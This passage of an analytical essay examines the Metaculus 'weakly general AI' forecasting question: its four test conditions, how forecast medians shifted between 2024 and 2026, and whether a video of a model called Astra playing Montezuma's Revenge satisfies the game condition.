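However, passing each test with some model is easier than passing all four under these terms. AI companies train on huge amounts of internet text, which probably includes more than ten SAT exams, and they rarely publish a list of what they used. Current models can do the mathematics easily, but a company would have to check a model's training data or train one specially to meet the ten-exam limit. The Turing test has a similar problem because commercial chatbots usually admit to being AI and refuse certain requests in a recognizable way. A judge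 could expose one by asking how to make a chemical weapon. A developer could probably train a model to act more like a person, but someone has to do it before the question can resolve.

### How the expected date moved

The table shows Metaculus medians for the 30-minute question and for weakly general AI.

| Date of the forecast | Learning the game in under 30 minutes | Weakly general AI |
|---|---|---|
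| December 2024 | July 2025 | |
| August 2025 | February 2026 | April 2027 |
| October 2025 | | October 2027 |
| November 2025 | April 2026 | November 2027 |
| July 2026 | | August 2028 |
| Undated, probably after July 2026 | | September 2027 |

The forecasters' median date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later between August 2025 and July 2026, staying about two years away. The surveyed researchers had similarly kept some tasks the same number of years away as time passed. If the undated figure is the latest, as seems likely, the median has since moved almost a year earlier. The release of Astra could explain that, but so could other AI news.

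The undated Metaculus forecast is very uncertain, with the middle half of its probability falling between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. The start of that range has already passed.

In the 30-minute column, the December 2024 forecast and both 2025 forecasts also gave dates only about half a year away. In August 2025, a quarter of the probability on Metaculus was on dates before 27 March 2025. Some forecasters may have thought that a system had already passed the test unnoticed, but many had probably just not updated their forecasts. With so few forecasters, a few old forecasts can noticeably shift the median.

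### Was the game too hard, or did nobody try?

The game remained an obstacle for general-purpose models until at least 2025. whybyfire judged that Operator could handle the reasoning needed to explore the rooms, but that seeing the screen and timing the movements were far beyond it. Weng's later experiment with a coding agent happened to come close to the test's conditions, since its limit of 20 million frames is about 93 hours of play, just under the 100 hours allowed. The agent's best program for Montezuma's Revenge scored 400 points, far below the human baseline.

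There is also evidence that researchers had stopped trying to improve their scores. In early 2021, Metaculus asked for the highest score in the game by a learning system without specialized knowledge, on two future dates:

| Date | Median forecast | Middle half of the forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 80,950 | 46,770 to 379,500 | 43,791 |
| February 2023 | 1,084,000 | 137,400 to over 1,500,000 | 43,791 |

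The first row comes from Metaculus' *What will the highest score be, on Atari 2600 Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) and the second from its *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021). The forecasters expected rapid progress, but the record did not change between the two dates and was close to Go-Explore's 2019 score. Their median forecast for 2023 was about 25 times too high. After Agent57, a higher score in this one game would have brought researchers little credit.

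In November 2025, one group of forecasters expected AI to learn Montezuma's Revenge from 30 minutes of play by April 2026, while another expected weakly general AI, which is allowed 100 hours, only in November 2027. If both groups took the terms seriously, the later date must reflect the need for a unified system, the other three tests, or the wait for someone to demonstrate all four, since the limit on play is looser. The comparison is imperfect because the groups were different and one was very small.

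Cost has become a weaker explanation. According to Tom's Hardware, the enthusiast who had Astra play Portal ran up a nominal bill of $571 for about two hours of action, which a $200 subscription covered. At that rate, about $285 an hour, a full 100 hours of play would cost around $29,000. ARC Prize gives a similar figure, $26,000, for Astra's run with its Standard harness. A successful attempt at Montezuma's Revenge should need much less than 100 hours.

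The chance that the question resolves can depend heavily on whether anyone runs the test. Suppose that by some date there is a 90% chance that a general model can meet the game condition, an 80% chance that the same model can meet the other three, and a 50% chance that someone then demonstrates all this. The chance that the question resolves is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36%. If a prize raised the last figure to 95%, the total would rise to 68% with no change in the technology.

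The game was probably the main obstacle in 2025. If Krug's video is representative of what Astra can do, most of the remaining delay comes from the test's other conditions and from no one having a strong reason to test them together. The exact contribution of each cause can't be worked out from the forecasts, because each forecast combines them all into a single date.

### Krug's video, condition by condition

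Getting through level 3 is a substantial achievement, since the first three levels contain almost everything in the game. But a player can clear a level without entering every room, so an agent that takes the same efficient route through all three levels could miss the same rooms each time. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* reports exploring rooms and clearing a level as separate results, stating that random network distillation periodically found all 24 rooms and solved the first level.

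So the rooms have to be counted, but the test's terms don't fully specify how. They probably refer to the 24 rooms of one level, but it is unclear whether the system has to visit all of them in a single attempt, or whether a room visited on the second level can replace one skipped on the first. A complete recording would let anyone count the rooms under each interpretation.

The test's terms do not seem to rule out pausing the game. They limit the system to the equivalent of 100 hours of real-time play, which measures how much experience it gets, but they do not require it to react in real time. A critic could object that a person at a console cannot stop the game before every jump, and that timing is a large part of the difficulty. That is a good reason to value a paused run less.

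The 100-hour limit is generous. Salimans and Chen's demonstration took about 15 minutes of play, so one long, successful attempt would use only a small part of it. Failed attempts should count too, but if Astra played at the same pace as in Portal, with two hours of action in every 24, one continuous run would take 50 days to reach the limit. The model had been available for less than a month by the end of September, so it could have exceeded the limit only with many parallel runs or a much faster setup.

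The requirement for visual input is harder to check from a video, because the viewer sees the screen but not the messages the model receives. A harness would break this requirement if it supplied the character's position, as the Portal harness did, or read the console's memory. Saving the game before a dangerous jump and restoring it after a fall would not count as using standard controls. Even permitted harness features can affect results a lot, as Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores showed.

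Astra has almost certainly read about the game. Its training text probably includes room descriptions, maps and advice on where to find the keys. Under a strict reading, a system that already knows the route is not learning the game from "just visual inputs". The phrase could also be read more loosely, as covering only what the system receives while it plays. The looser reading fits the test's wording better, because the SAT condition explicitly limits the training data and the game condition does not. People can also read a manual before they play. But knowing the route makes the result much weaker evidence that the model could learn an unfamiliar game.

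This knowledge could matter even more for the 30-minute question. If Astra cleared the levels on one of its first attempts, it may have needed less than half an hour of game time. Whether that counts as learning to play in 30 minutes depends on whether the forecasters meant learning from scratch.

Finally, a video of one game can demonstrate at most one of the four conditions. Astra can probably explain what it sees and does, which would help with the requirement for a unified system. It would be less clear that the system was unified if the model wrote a separate program that then played by itself. Someone would still have to show that the model passes the Turing test and meets the limit on SAT exams.

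Astra may well be able to meet the game condition, but a run through three levels does not show that it has. In a better test, which would be easy to design, the tester would ask the model to visit every room, send it only screen images, forbid saved positions, and publish every message and attempt.

### The headline and the fine print

Metaculus previously gave this question a much more ambitious title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, but the same four conditions. Even then, Metaculus acknowledged in the introduction that the definition set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than a related question about human-machine parity. By March 2023, the title referred to "weakly general AI", as in the version Our World in Data republished as *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020).

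The new title is more accurate, but readers may still mistake the median for the date when AI will be able to do most office work. All four tasks are short, and none requires a system to carry out a project over several weeks, so a model could pass every test and still be a poor replacement for an employee. Conversely, a system could do valuable work in many professions while the question stays open because its developer trained it on too many SAT exams.

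Some forecasters may also be answering the headline. In October 2025, the five factors listed on Anthony's question as influencing the date included a war over Taiwan, delays in connecting data centers to the power grid, and an AI becoming a student at an art university in Vienna. None of the five mentioned Atari or any of the other three tests. The list is only weak evidence of how people chose their dates, since power shortages could delay any advance in AI. But a forecaster who thinks mainly about such factors may give a sensible answer to a different question.

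The case for detailed terms is that vague ones cause more arguments. A Manifold market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, was based on the Metaculus question, whose median was then October 2025. It would resolve as true only if industry experts agreed that the milestone had been reached. One trader refused to bet on those terms, arguing that industry experts are biased. Another bet against it specifically because of the Montezuma's Revenge and "unified" conditions. The market's probability was 29% at one point.

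Detailed terms also prevent people from changing the standard after they see a result. Without the 24-room condition, enthusiasts could say that clearing one level was enough, and skeptics could demand a world record. In 2025, whybyfire argued that Operator had met the game condition "per its original intention", even though it could not play the real game. Someone else could describe that intention differently, with no clear way to settle the disagreement.

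The test's precise wording has narrowed disputes but not ended them, because "explore", "learn" and "unified" can each be read in more than one way. People who disagree about Krug's video can ask how many rooms Astra entered and what information it received. Those questions are easier to settle than whether Astra is generally intelligent, but answering them provides little evidence of general intelligence either way.
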